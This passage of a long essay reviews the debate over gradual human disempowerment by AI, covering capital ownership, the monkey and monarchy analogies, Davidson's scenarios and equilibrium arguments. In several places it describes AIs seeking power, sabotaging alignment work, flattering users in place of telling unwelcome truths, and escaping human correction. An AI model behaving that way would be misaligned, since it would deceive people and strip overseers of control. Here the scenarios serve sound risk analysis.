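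He later extended the analogy in his reply to Greenblatt. In this version, the monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions, and only some monkeys have representatives. Companies bid for the forest and governments tax it. Even monkeys with money in index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud called this the closest simple analogy he had found and invited people to point out where it failed.

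The analogy fails in at least three places. Filan noticed one immediately. If every AI were aligned with people, it would be as though every human were an animal rights activist, and nobody would bid for the forest except on behalf of other monkeys. The analogy holds only if many powerful AIs work for somebody or something else, so it depends on Kulveit's point about institutions.

Monkeys also never owned the city, whereas people will enter the age of AGI owning nearly everything, with human laws, courts and armies, and can use that position to decide what AIs may do. People can also tell their AI representatives what they want, question them, compare them with others and switch if they do a bad job, while monkeys cannot instruct or replace their activists.

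The analogy is more convincing about resources. An AI that looks after someone has to spend resources on that person, which leaves it less to invest in growth than an AI that looks after nobody. Duvenaud told Filan that people would be in an unstable position if their wishes conflicted with growth in this way, because they could not strike or rebel if things went badly for them.

How much this matters depends on how much it costs to support people. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP. Another commenter objected that food alone is a low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would cost closer to 100% of current GDP. But if the economy grew a hundredfold, that would be only 1% of it. The monkeys' advocates would have a difficult job during the transition, but it would get easier later if land and energy did not become too expensive.

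### Whether owners would keep their share

Greenblatt did not mind AIs making the decisions as long as people ultimately got to spend the profits. His view therefore relies on people continuing to own things.

Some writers expect ownership to become more secure after AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, which predicts that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and will therefore earn the same rate of return. Rich people will stay rich and poor people will stay poor. This would be grim for anyone who starts with nothing, but people as a group would own almost everything.

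Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, predicts the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Like Duvenaud, he cites as a precedent the landed aristocrats who missed out on the new fortunes of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital when industry needed enormous investment, yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best.

Millidge thinks this happened partly because the most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways, which the aristocrats did not understand. They also could not have protected themselves by buying a little of everything, because most of the growth went to new firms, many of which grew from a small loan and never needed outside investors again. He points out that even now nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley.

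Landowners also could not charge newcomers enough. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent to take nearly all of the surplus, but they did not know what a cotton mill would earn on the same site. The mill owner did know, and kept the difference. Millidge expects AIs to know more than human investors about new industries, and so to capture some of the gains even if people own all the capital at first.

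He argues that any leak of value away from the original owners is eventually fatal. If they lose 1% of the value in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically towards zero. Taken literally, this would halve their share after 69 rounds. But owners generally keep what they already have and lose part of what is new, so their share declines more slowly. Suppose newcomers take a fraction *x* of the new wealth that the original owners' capital produces each time the economy doubles, and everyone reinvests everything. After *n* doublings, the original owners' share is (1 − *x*/2)^*n*. Ten doublings would make the economy about a thousand times larger.

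| Leak to newcomers (*x*) | Original owners' share after 10 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 6% |

So a small leak would hardly matter for a very long time, while a large one would matter within a few doublings. Millidge thinks today's incumbents probably capture less than half of new value. If AIs were the newcomers, that would put people near the bottom row.

That condition matters because the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were other people. People as a group lose their share only if AIs, or companies that no person really controls, can keep what they earn. In one forum exchange, a commenter argued that AIs would never accumulate wealth because competition would force them to spend all their wages on renting computers to run on. Duvenaud replied that the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow. Some companies earn more than they spend and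 invest the surplus in lasting advantages.

Replying on Kulveit's behalf, Duvenaud also addressed the suggestion that AI advisers could invest for everyone. He repeated that most people could not legally buy shares in the leading AI companies. Another commenter responded that AIs would face the same restrictions, so the restrictions would concentrate wealth among a few well-placed people rather than transfer it to machines. Duvenaud thought AIs inside the successful companies could still copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage, but the commenter did not see why they would outpace people with the same access and equally good AI help. The commenter's argument seems stronger. Restrictions on investors are a reason to worry about inequality, and only indirectly about humanity as a whole.

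Duvenaud's stronger point was that if everyone lived on investments, a single theft or bad law could do far more harm than it does now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Readers also disputed the history in Millidge's essay. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this average mainly counts the few British families who kept their titles. Nobles made up perhaps 3 to 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people in the eighteenth century, and very few of their descendants live on rents from land. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, wrote that most people do not think the decline of the aristocracy was bad.

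A more damaging objection was that the aristocrats did not have aligned industrialists, since mill owners worked for their own profit. If aristocrats had owned, say, 80% of the capital, and 80% of industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their wealth. Greenblatt's argument assumes that kind of devotion, so the decline of the aristocracy does little to refute it. That history is a much better guide to what would happen if people owned the assets but the AIs managing those assets had other aims.

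### The power of a king

Millidge's last reason is that owners often have little control over what they own. A company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders do and spend all their time on it, so shareholders can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. The gap would be larger with AI managers, so people might lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

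Kulveit illustrated the same distinction between formal and real power with the British monarch. Tax officials in the United Kingdom work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traces to the customs collectors of the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what the collectors charged and could spend the money. The collectors still work in the king's name, but he no longer decides what they charge or how the money is spent. Similarly, AIs could collect income on behalf of human owners who had almost no say in how the AIs collected it or what happened to it.

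One commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power through slow, quiet change. Parliament defeated Charles I in war, then had him tried and beheaded. James II lost his throne after he too tried to override Parliament. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to these two and to Louis XVI in France. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the others, than like gradual disempowerment.

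The objection holds for the seventeenth century but is weaker for what came afterwards. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, and none has dismissed a government since William IV in 1834. Nobody abolished the power to refuse, and every act of Parliament still requires royal assent. So formal power can stay intact for centuries after real power has gone, though in this case it took a civil war to start the process.

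Charles I lost his throne partly because many of his subjects refused to obey him. A king with perfectly obedient soldiers and tax collectors might have kept it, which supports Greenblatt's view. But modern British officials are loyal too. They serve the Crown, which over time came to mean the state rather than the monarch personally. Once officials owed their duty to the king's office, this change didn't require anyone to disobey him. An AI that faithfully served "the company" or "the government" could leave its human leaders in a similar position, which is what Kulveit fears.

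### What the two sides agree on

Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepted that an AI would prevent gradual disempowerment if it did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but he denied that doing what its developer wants and approves of would be enough. Greenblatt was discussing AIs aligned with individual people, and he agreed that aligning every AI as closely as possible with an organisation's mission would be dangerous.

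Greenblatt also conceded that almost everyone might lose their job and that a few people might end up with most of the power. He did not think a typical person should find his argument reassuring. He claimed that some humans would remain in control and could cheaply support the rest. Most people would still face relative disempowerment.

Both sides see value in alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AIs may be necessary but is not sufficient, and they also recommend AI representatives. Duvenaud has conceded that gradual disempowerment may be an extension of the alignment problem rather than a separate one. This barely weakens his argument, since he and his co-authors had always applied the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as machines. Treating disempowerment as an alignment problem gives technical researchers more to work on, including how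 to build an AI that serves a person rather than the company that supplies it, and how two such AIs could make promises that each side can verify.

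## Whether the process is likely, harmful and hard to reverse

Tom Davidson spent a couple of days on the gradual disempowerment paper, then published what he called very rough reactions as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit, Duvenaud and a co-author replied in the comments. Davidson liked much of the paper, especially the point that culture has so far had to keep people productive and alive. But he doubted that gradual disempowerment was a separate risk and preferred to treat it as a useful way of looking at two others, misaligned AI and the concentration of power in a few hands.

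### How likely it is

Davidson looked for a scenario that did not depend on misaligned AI, disempowered everyone and not just most people, and was about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. He had not heard one that met all three conditions. He accepted that everyone could lose power even after researchers had solved technical alignment, but guessed that this was a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

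That guess covers only one of the outcomes he discussed:

| Who loses power | What the AI is like | Covered by the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Aligned | Yes |
| Everyone | Somewhat misaligned, but not seeking power | No, and he thought it might be plausible |
| Everyone | Seeking power | No, he counted this as AI takeover |
| Everyone except a small elite | Aligned or not | No, he counted this as power concentration |

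Davidson found the last row much more convincing than the first. He agreed that competition could strip most people of influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs, without anyone setting out to seize power. The difference between the rows would probably matter little to a bus driver who lost her job and her political influence this way.

One of the paper's authors objected that a risk does not have to be as likely as an AI takeover to be worth considering. Davidson agreed and qualified his statement. The same author thought that safe AI might perform so much worse than unsafe AI that companies under pressure would leave out the safety methods even if researchers had found them. Misaligned AI would then exist even though alignment had been solved.

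Davidson's guess was low mainly because he thought somebody would be able to stop the process. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. At worst, he suggested, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed, and control the AIs' resources afterwards.

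The co-author could easily imagine such people losing power. They might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, since there is usually no obviously correct division. They might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it pleases. Anyone who accepts such a bargain gains a temporary advantage, which puts pressure on the others to do the same. Davidson expected people to become more careful once they had very good lives that they expected to be long. That seems reasonable for an individual, but caution would not help a leader whose rivals were reckless.

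Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about culture. Davidson argued that people who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy people who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that this underestimates how much culture determines what people want. He pointed out that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, although their owners have almost no money. He said they even influence Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would still own the AIs that produced culture, and that ideas that harm someone usually also reduce that person's influence. Kulveit's example is good evidence that the poor can influence the rich, but it doesn't show that they can persuade the rich to give up their wealth.

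Duvenaud is much more pessimistic overall. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded on 21 August 2025, he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%, with doom meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That April he had put it at 85%, according to the podcast interview *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (Doom Debates, 2025). Both figures are personal judgements, and they may not refer to quite the same outcome.

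Neither is a probability of gradual disempowerment, since a sudden takeover would also destroy much of what people value. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expected people to lose influence slowly for a while, perhaps until machines had taken over much of the military, and then to lose the rest quickly through a coup or some new kind of cartel.

His high probability and Davidson's low guess are compatible. Suppose the total risk is 75%, and it consists entirely of Davidson's two larger dangers and the outcome he thought ten times less likely. That outcome would then have a probability of about 7%, and the other two would have about 68% together. A 7% risk of something permanent would still be very large. But Davidson did not give a total, and someone who thought it was 10% would put the risk of that outcome at less than 1%.

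### The missing scenario

Davidson complained that the paper was not concrete enough about how a small group of powerful people could lose power. He wanted examples of harmful things that somebody would have a strong incentive to do, such as ceasing to grow food, and some estimate of how strong the incentive would be. When he tried to think of examples himself, the pressures did not seem strong to him.

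Duvenaud conceded to Wiblin that the subject was so fuzzy and so far in the future that any particular scenario sounded a bit far-fetched. In the comments on Davidson's post, he compared the argument to predicting that a chess master will beat a beginner, which doesn't require knowing the moves. The comparison gives him little support, because that prediction rests on many past games and on the master trying to win. Nobody has seen a civilization stop needing its people, and in the paper's account nobody is trying to disempower them.

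Davidson gave the most detailed scenario in the exchange, trying to make the best case he could for the view he doubted. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. The AIs don't seek power, but they spend some of their effort on projects of their own that no person values. Businesses use them anyway because those that refuse fall behind.

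People then adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, such as that an AI is entitled to its own projects and that what happens in 20 years is not their concern. They prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies gradually stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths. Some sensible people invest carefully, but their share of the economy still shrinks. By the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AIs that keep more than 99% of the value they produce for their own purposes.

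Governments in this scenario cannot agree to stop, partly because they cannot check one another's AIs. To confirm that a rival's AI would keep a promise, a country's AI would have to inspect the rival's code and training data. The rival refuses because it cannot be sure the inspecting AI won't pass on its secrets. Each AI would need to pass an inspection before the other country let it inspect theirs.

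This convinced Davidson more than he had expected, but he still thought such large cultural changes unlikely, because cultures often change as older generations die, and in this future people might live indefinitely. Duvenaud replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone. He added that spending increasing time with AIs would change a culture much as mass immigration can.

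Davidson then considered a version of the story in which alignment is solved. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it because it makes them look bad, and eventually their own managers can't access it either. He thought this was coherent but not a large risk. An AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, he reasoned, so it might well be truthful elsewhere too, and employees would have good reasons to want a truthful version for themselves.

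### Whether handing over decisions would be harmful

The paper mostly treats handing decisions from people to machines as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a great improvement, and refusing could be a grave mistake. In his view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, while an aligned AI could have none of these faults and still want what people want. He compared leaving people in charge once such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. For example, if an AI could run a city's flood defences better than any engineer, residents who insisted on human engineers would have less control over whether their homes flooded.

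The paper's own definition of alignment helps Davidson here. Kulveit and colleagues call a state aligned if it governs as people want. The definition doesn't specify who governs, so a state run entirely by machines could meet it. To rebut Davidson, they would have to show that the machines' decisions would drift away from what people want, or that people could not take back the decision-making if that happened. Otherwise, they would have to argue that making one's own decisions is valuable even when the results are worse.

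Kulveit made his best argument for drift in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, while answering a reply he often heard from alignment researchers. They said that future aligned AIs would either solve the problem or fail to exist, in which case everyone was doomed anyway. He allowed that better thinking might be enough. But, as in his exchange with Greenblatt, he expected a powerful AI to serve the company or government that built it. By the time such an institution had a superintelligent AI, weaker AIs would already have made people less important inside it and changed its goals, so an AI that faithfully served it might not serve the public at all.

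The paper's other co-author in the exchange feared that people might deliberately build power-seeking AIs and hand them power, even if they knew how to build safer ones. Davidson admitted that people should plausibly demand a higher standard of alignment before handing over any power. But he thought that keeping AI from replacing people would very likely be a mistake once there was strong evidence that it was deeply aligned, and he read many of the paper's proposals as doing this.

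Whether people can take decisions back seems more important than whether machines make them. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut can still ask for a second opinion or sue. A country that gives its army to an AI may have nobody left who could remove the AI. This reply to Davidson does not depend on human judgement being good, and it allows people to hand over many decisions as long as they keep some independent way to reverse them.

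The remaining disagreement is about values, so evidence about wages or elections could not settle it. Matthew Barnett has suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical perspective, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss a catastrophe in itself.

Some people might also choose to replace humanity, which Davidson and Duvenaud call successionism. Duvenaud thought that a government or a rich owner would probably find some version of this more appealing than continuing to support people as they are. They might prefer a simulation that replayed humanity's best days, or they might make everyone live as software to save money and prevent extreme suffering. He added that living as software might also be a good outcome if someone did it well enough. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be very cheap, even if each person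 could have eight children, though the limit would have to be stricter in the longer term.

Another commenter was more hopeful about persuasion. The commenter argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, partly because he was right about many things and partly because nobody on the other side was as witty. AI could make wit plentiful. Even if groups that favoured people paid for only 1% of AI-made culture, their share could be nearly as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the message they liked. The commenter hoped that people would then give up power only if that was the right choice. But if people choose whatever they like best, they may choose flattery, as they do in Davidson's scenario.

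### Whether people could still change course

Davidson would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and the AIs or people behind it will resist. Gradual disempowerment would be slower, so people would have time to notice it. They would also understand it far better than anyone can now, have powerful AI to help them, and have a strong reason to act if they all stood to lose.

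Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that people would be losing the means to act, such as strikes and mutinies, while they waited. Waiting therefore has a drawback even if it brings better information.

As an invented example, suppose people start with 100 units of bargaining power and lose 10 a year, and a major reform requires 60. They can pass the reform until the end of the fourth year. If they take five years to agree that something is wrong, they have only 50 units left and cannot pass it. If they lose only 5 units a year, they have eight years and can act in time. So whether the process is gradual matters less than whether it is slower than political reform, which can take decades.

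People might also get little useful warning. Wages could rise for years before collapsing, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and most goods could become cheaper throughout. Davidson himself thought AI advisers would be more likely to warn people that everyone might die than that they might end up with a much worse future than they could have had. Duvenaud had asked him why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers now. Duvenaud also told Wiblin that companies become more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone can see it happening and it has happened countless times before.

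Davidson had another reason to expect the problem to correct itself. Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks if AIs are good enough not to seize power but still somewhat misaligned, and he doubted this could last. Companies would have millions of superintelligent AIs, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, work on alignment for years. If the AIs were aligned enough to make progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

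He noticed a gap in this himself. It might still be hard to work out what people would want on reflection, especially as the economy became more complicated, and AIs that didn't want to sabotage the work might still not care about finishing it. Better alignment research could also make one problem worse. If the AIs already do what a company or a ministry wants, as Kulveit expects, further research may just help them do it more reliably.

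Davidson did suggest one early measure, in which the state would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without the government redistributing money every year. A later parliament could repeal the rule, but taking everyone's investments would probably be harder than trimming an annual payment like Alaska's.

On balance, Davidson is right that nobody can yet design good remedies for problems nobody has observed. But measures that depend on people having power, such as constitutional guarantees and a wide distribution of assets, are easier to win while people still have it.

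### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit thought that many people never reached these objections. He wrote *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* after a year and a half of conversations with people who took other AI risks seriously, and described two ways they avoided the argument. He presented the essay as a personal account that his co-authors had not endorsed.

One was the shell game, in which people relied on the state to make up for lost wages and on democratic culture to keep the state working. Kulveit borrowed the term from an essay about technical alignment. He met the pattern most often among specialists who had sophisticated tools for studying one system and tended to assume that the others would keep working.

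Kulveit used "flinch" to mean following the argument and then turning away to a more familiar topic. A researcher might accept that AI will make people less important to the economy, but then want to discuss the details of the economic model, or whether machines will ever give better massages than people, instead of asking what happens to the state. Others say the paper only retells a story they already know, such as Christiano's.

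The shell-game charge is fair against some critics. A critic who says that the state will redistribute income has to explain what will keep the state willing to do so. But the charge can also apply to the paper's supporters, who may explain the loss of culture by the loss of income, the loss of income by a failing state, and the state's failure by a change in culture. The paper's other co-author in the exchange argued that culture and the economy could easily go wrong together. Davidson answered that he did not see why three systems that start out fairly well aligned wouldn't keep one another aligned. Neither showed which outcome was more likely. That depends on whether the pressure to replace people is stronger than the influence people start with.

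The flinch only describes how critics react. People turn away from bad arguments as well as uncomfortable ones, and an observer may be unable to tell the two reactions apart. Some readers offered Kulveit a more ordinary explanation: people have little time, most grand theories about AI and civilization are poor, and a short summary of this one had not persuaded them. He answered that he meant people who did engage with the argument, not the many who ignored it.

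Kulveit also suspected that people neglect the argument partly because of their careers. The AI companies grew out of worries about the technical risks of AGI, and it is unclear whether their plans would help with a slow loss of influence, so their researchers have little reason to dwell on it. He noted that Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes future progress in biology in detail but is very vague about the economy. Outside the companies, he guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. Careers may explain the neglect, but that isn't evidence that the argument is correct. Kulveit admitted that he didn't know what was really going on.

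### A critic who expects a fight

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are unlikely to happen as described because they leave out how people will react. He argued that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that would hold it back, so in their scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

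The 2025 paper discusses regulation, taxes and human oversight as remedies that people could adopt, but gives little attention to the reactions that AI might provoke anyway. Jedlička reads the paper as assuming that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolt.

Jedlička's alternative starts from the observation that people respond to what they believe is happening. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if workers blame AI for a round of redundancies, their anger can have political effects even if the managers had other reasons. Jedlička argues that such beliefs matter when organisations act on them. His examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He notes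 that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers.

He imagines two political blocs growing out of this. "AI-loyalists" would include everyone whose living depended on the AI industry, from its owners to the staff of firms that serve it. "Anti-AI radicals" would oppose them, having experienced the technology mainly through lost jobs or lost autonomy. If governments did nothing for the radicals, the two blocs could come into open conflict.

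Personal relationships with AI could strengthen either side. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that could not speak, and used them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might later defend AI's place in society. But psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom they value try to regain it, so others might rebel against a machine that was always guiding or watching them.

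Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. Early decisions can be hard to undo, like the railway track width that Britain set in its Gauge Act of 1846, and countries are already making different decisions about AI. He thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better than others because of its tradition of social protection, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues, in contrast, expect disempowerment to be global and permanent.

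He calls this turning point a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as the arrival of AGI. In a social singularity, people expect that threshold and react so strongly that they change how AI develops or who controls it. This could happen years before the technology arrives, or prevent it from arriving. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it by frightening people into action.

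Jedlička argues convincingly that the early stages would be less smooth than the paper suggests. His historical examples are less helpful for the later stages. The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters won limits on AI by refusing to write for studios that still needed scripts, but a strike would accomplish much less if machines could write them. The argument about different countries has a similar weakness, since it relies on differences that exist today, while the paper predicts that competition will put countries that keep people in charge at a disadvantage.

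So the timing of resistance matters a great deal. People who organise while employers and armies still need them could redirect the process. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that governments that suppress a revolt can end up more secure. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of futures that researchers consider, and does not provide a predictive model or a procedure for constructing better scenarios.

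### Which danger to work on first

Even people who accept the argument may sensibly decide to work on something else. One technical alignment researcher, commenting on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, had not read the paper but had seen similar arguments elsewhere and did not know how to refute them. The researcher had many ideas for technical alignment but none for this problem, and admitted feeling an impulse to dismiss it as a result. The researcher planned to continue with technical work, which was going well, but thought others should consider working on the slower problem of gradual disempowerment.

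Kulveit considers the risk of a sudden loss of control "real and unacceptably high" and does not claim that gradual disempowerment is more urgent. He says gradual disempowerment matters most if a sudden loss of control doesn't happen first. Duvenaud also thinks society spends far too little on preventing a sudden loss of control, and he accepts that progress on gradual disempowerment is much harder. Researchers can already start testing whether a language model will deceive its users, but anyone who wants to keep a state serving citizens it no longer depends on must first work out what such a state would look like.

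## What a good equilibrium would have to be

An equilibrium is a state that lasts because nothing in it pushes it to change. Duvenaud and his fellow organisers named their workshops after "civilizational equilibria", arrangements of people, AIs and institutions that survive competition and shocks. They borrowed the word mostly from game theory, the mathematics of situations where the best choice depends on what others choose. Game theorists define it much more strictly.

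### Nash equilibria and stable strategies

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while everyone else stayed the same. The two states in the earlier arms race reach one when both hand their armies to AI, because a state that went back to human officers on its own would score 1 instead of 4. Both would prefer to keep their officers and score 8 each, but without a treaty that is not an equilibrium, since either could get 10 by switching to AI.

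A Nash equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it. A game can also have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a stricter condition in 1973 to explain animal behaviour. Animals don't calculate payoffs, but the types that do well leave more offspring. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost the whole population follows it, a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread. Let *E*(*A*, *B*) be the payoff to someone who plays *A* against someone who plays *B*. Then *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *T*, either

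- *E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*), or
- *E*(*S*, *S*) = *E*(*T*, *S*) and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*).

Newcomers playing *T* are rare at first, so nearly everybody meets players of *S*, and *S* is usually stable if it does better than *T* in those meetings. If the two do equally well, *S* has to do better than *T* in the rare meetings with newcomers. In the arms race without a treaty, handing over is evolutionarily stable because 4 is more than 1.

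The condition for ties matters for cooperation. Suppose everyone in a town plays "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other person did last time. A newcomer who always cooperates does exactly as well, since nobody cheats. Tit for tat has no advantage over the newcomer in any meeting, so it fails the condition. Unconditional cooperators can then become common by chance, and cheats can exploit them. A society might likewise lose its safeguards during a long period when nobody needs them.

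The workshop organisers use "equilibrium" more loosely. In their 2025 announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", and whether future civilizations have several "basins of attraction", which are sets of starting points that all lead to the same end. In the 2026 call for applications, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they wrote about "good stable states" and equilibria that preserve human values even when those values are not competitive.

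None of this specifies the players, their options or their payoffs, so nobody can check whether a proposed arrangement meets either formal condition. Both conditions would also be too weak here. Nash's covers only one player changing strategy at a time, but several companies could abandon an agreement together. Maynard Smith and Price's covers a few newcomers whose strategies are known in advance, and AGI would bring players and strategies that nobody has seen. "Civilizational equilibrium" is best read as a metaphor for an arrangement that lasts.

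A good equilibrium may need constant adjustment, rather than staying in place by itself. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, start from the "narrow corridor" described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a society stays free only while the state and its citizens keep each other in check. They argue that AGI could push countries out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state far more power to watch and control people or by making private groups with AGI stronger than the state.

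### Good, lasting and within reach

A proposed arrangement has to be good for people, resist competition and be reachable from the present situation.

Two states that both keep human officers but don't inspect each other may serve their citizens well until one of them cheats. A worldwide dictatorship with an automated army could last for centuries and be dreadful to live under. A treaty that let rival powers inspect each other's AIs might be both good and lasting. But in Tom Davidson's scenario the two countries can't reach it, because neither will let the other inspect first.

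People do sometimes move from one equilibrium to another. Swedes drove on the left until one morning in September 1967, when the government moved everyone to the right. No driver could safely have changed sides alone. The government could do this because it had authority over every road in the country, and because drivers were happy to keep right once everyone else did. Nobody has that kind of authority over both the United States and China.

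### Growing more slowly than a neighbour

The test of competition looks hardest to pass if treating people well slows growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two societies start with equal output. Society A spends generously on its citizens and grows 3% a year, while Society B spends as little as it can on its own and grows 4%. After *t* years, A's share of their combined output is 1/(1 + (1.04/1.03)^*t*).

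| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 72 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 33% |
| 238 | 1,136 | 11,322 | 9% |

A never shrinks. If its population stays the same, its citizens are on average over a thousand times richer after 238 years. But they live beside a society ten times as large as their own, which is relative disempowerment.

Their small share could become dangerous if the two societies compete for something that doesn't grow, such as land, or if B threatens A. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states with no authority above them try to preserve their relative power, because they can be threatened without warning and cannot count on help. It adds that a state's economic competitiveness could come from its ability to automate labour. A state in A's position might therefore cut spending on its citizens long before anyone attacked it.

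This result assumes, among other things, that the gap in growth lasts for centuries. If B's advantage disappeared after 20 years, A would keep 45% of the total from then on. But AI could make everything happen faster. With growth rates of 30% and 40%, A would fall to a third of the total in about nine years.

The example also assumes that kindness always lowers growth by a full percentage point. Suppose A's citizens want a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of A's original output. This slows A's growth to 3% in the first year, but the effect becomes trivial as A gets richer. A's output after *t* years is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.04^*t*, and its share never falls below about 43%. People who want a decent living are much easier to support than people who want their living standards to rise as fast as the economy. Greenblatt's argument that AIs could cheaply support everyone is strongest for the first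 group.

Finally, the two societies in the example never trade or invest in each other. If they did, A's citizens might buy part of B's economy. If those citizens kept a constant fifth of it, their share of the combined economy would approach 20% instead of zero, provided that B's courts continued to respect foreign ownership.

A could also deter B. North Korea's economy is well under 1% of the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unattractive. Deterrence would protect A only as long as its weapons still worked against a richer, more advanced rival.

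Or the societies could make a binding agreement that both will spend on their citizens as A does. Both would then grow at 3%, and A would keep half of the total. B might well agree if it neglected its citizens only because it feared falling behind. But if B wanted to grow as fast as possible, A would have nothing to offer it.

### Carlsmith's locusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, thinks that people who write about competition too often confuse these two kinds of rival. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He worries that anyone who gives these up for power becomes more likely to win, much as a demanding employer might gain by not allowing holidays.

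Carlsmith expects people to become uncompetitive at almost every kind of work in the long run. Keeping human labour important to the economy would take massive restrictions on competition, and he doubts this is the right path. But human values could still compete if AIs did the work. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values.

That arrangement requires technical alignment, which may take time and money. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment tax" and then imagines that researchers have reduced it to zero. He thinks the cleanest way to state the worry behind gradual disempowerment is that another tax would remain, because some values may be a disadvantage in themselves.

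Carlsmith separates this problem from negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than they needed to be. Examples include arms races and a race to colonise space in which each party uses extra resources to travel faster, although all would prefer to go slowly. He is optimistic that such rivals will often make a deal, since nobody wants the waste. Rylan Schaeffer, who attended a shorter version of the talk, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025) that the chances of such coordination were "not at all clear".

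Deals stop helping if Greenblatt's strategy-stealing assumption fails, meaning that an AI working for people cannot simply copy its rivals' strategies. Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian maximizing happiness and a machine maximizing paperclips. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make, so neither has an advantage.

His main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip machine would not, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. The utilitarian and the paperclip machine could agree not to burn galaxies, but the locust has no reason to join them because it wants to burn them. Duvenaud raised a similar concern with Wiblin, that even a civilization with aligned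 AI might head for "growth for growth's sake".

Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values could be a handicap:

- Good agents may refuse to lie or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which they would hate to cause.
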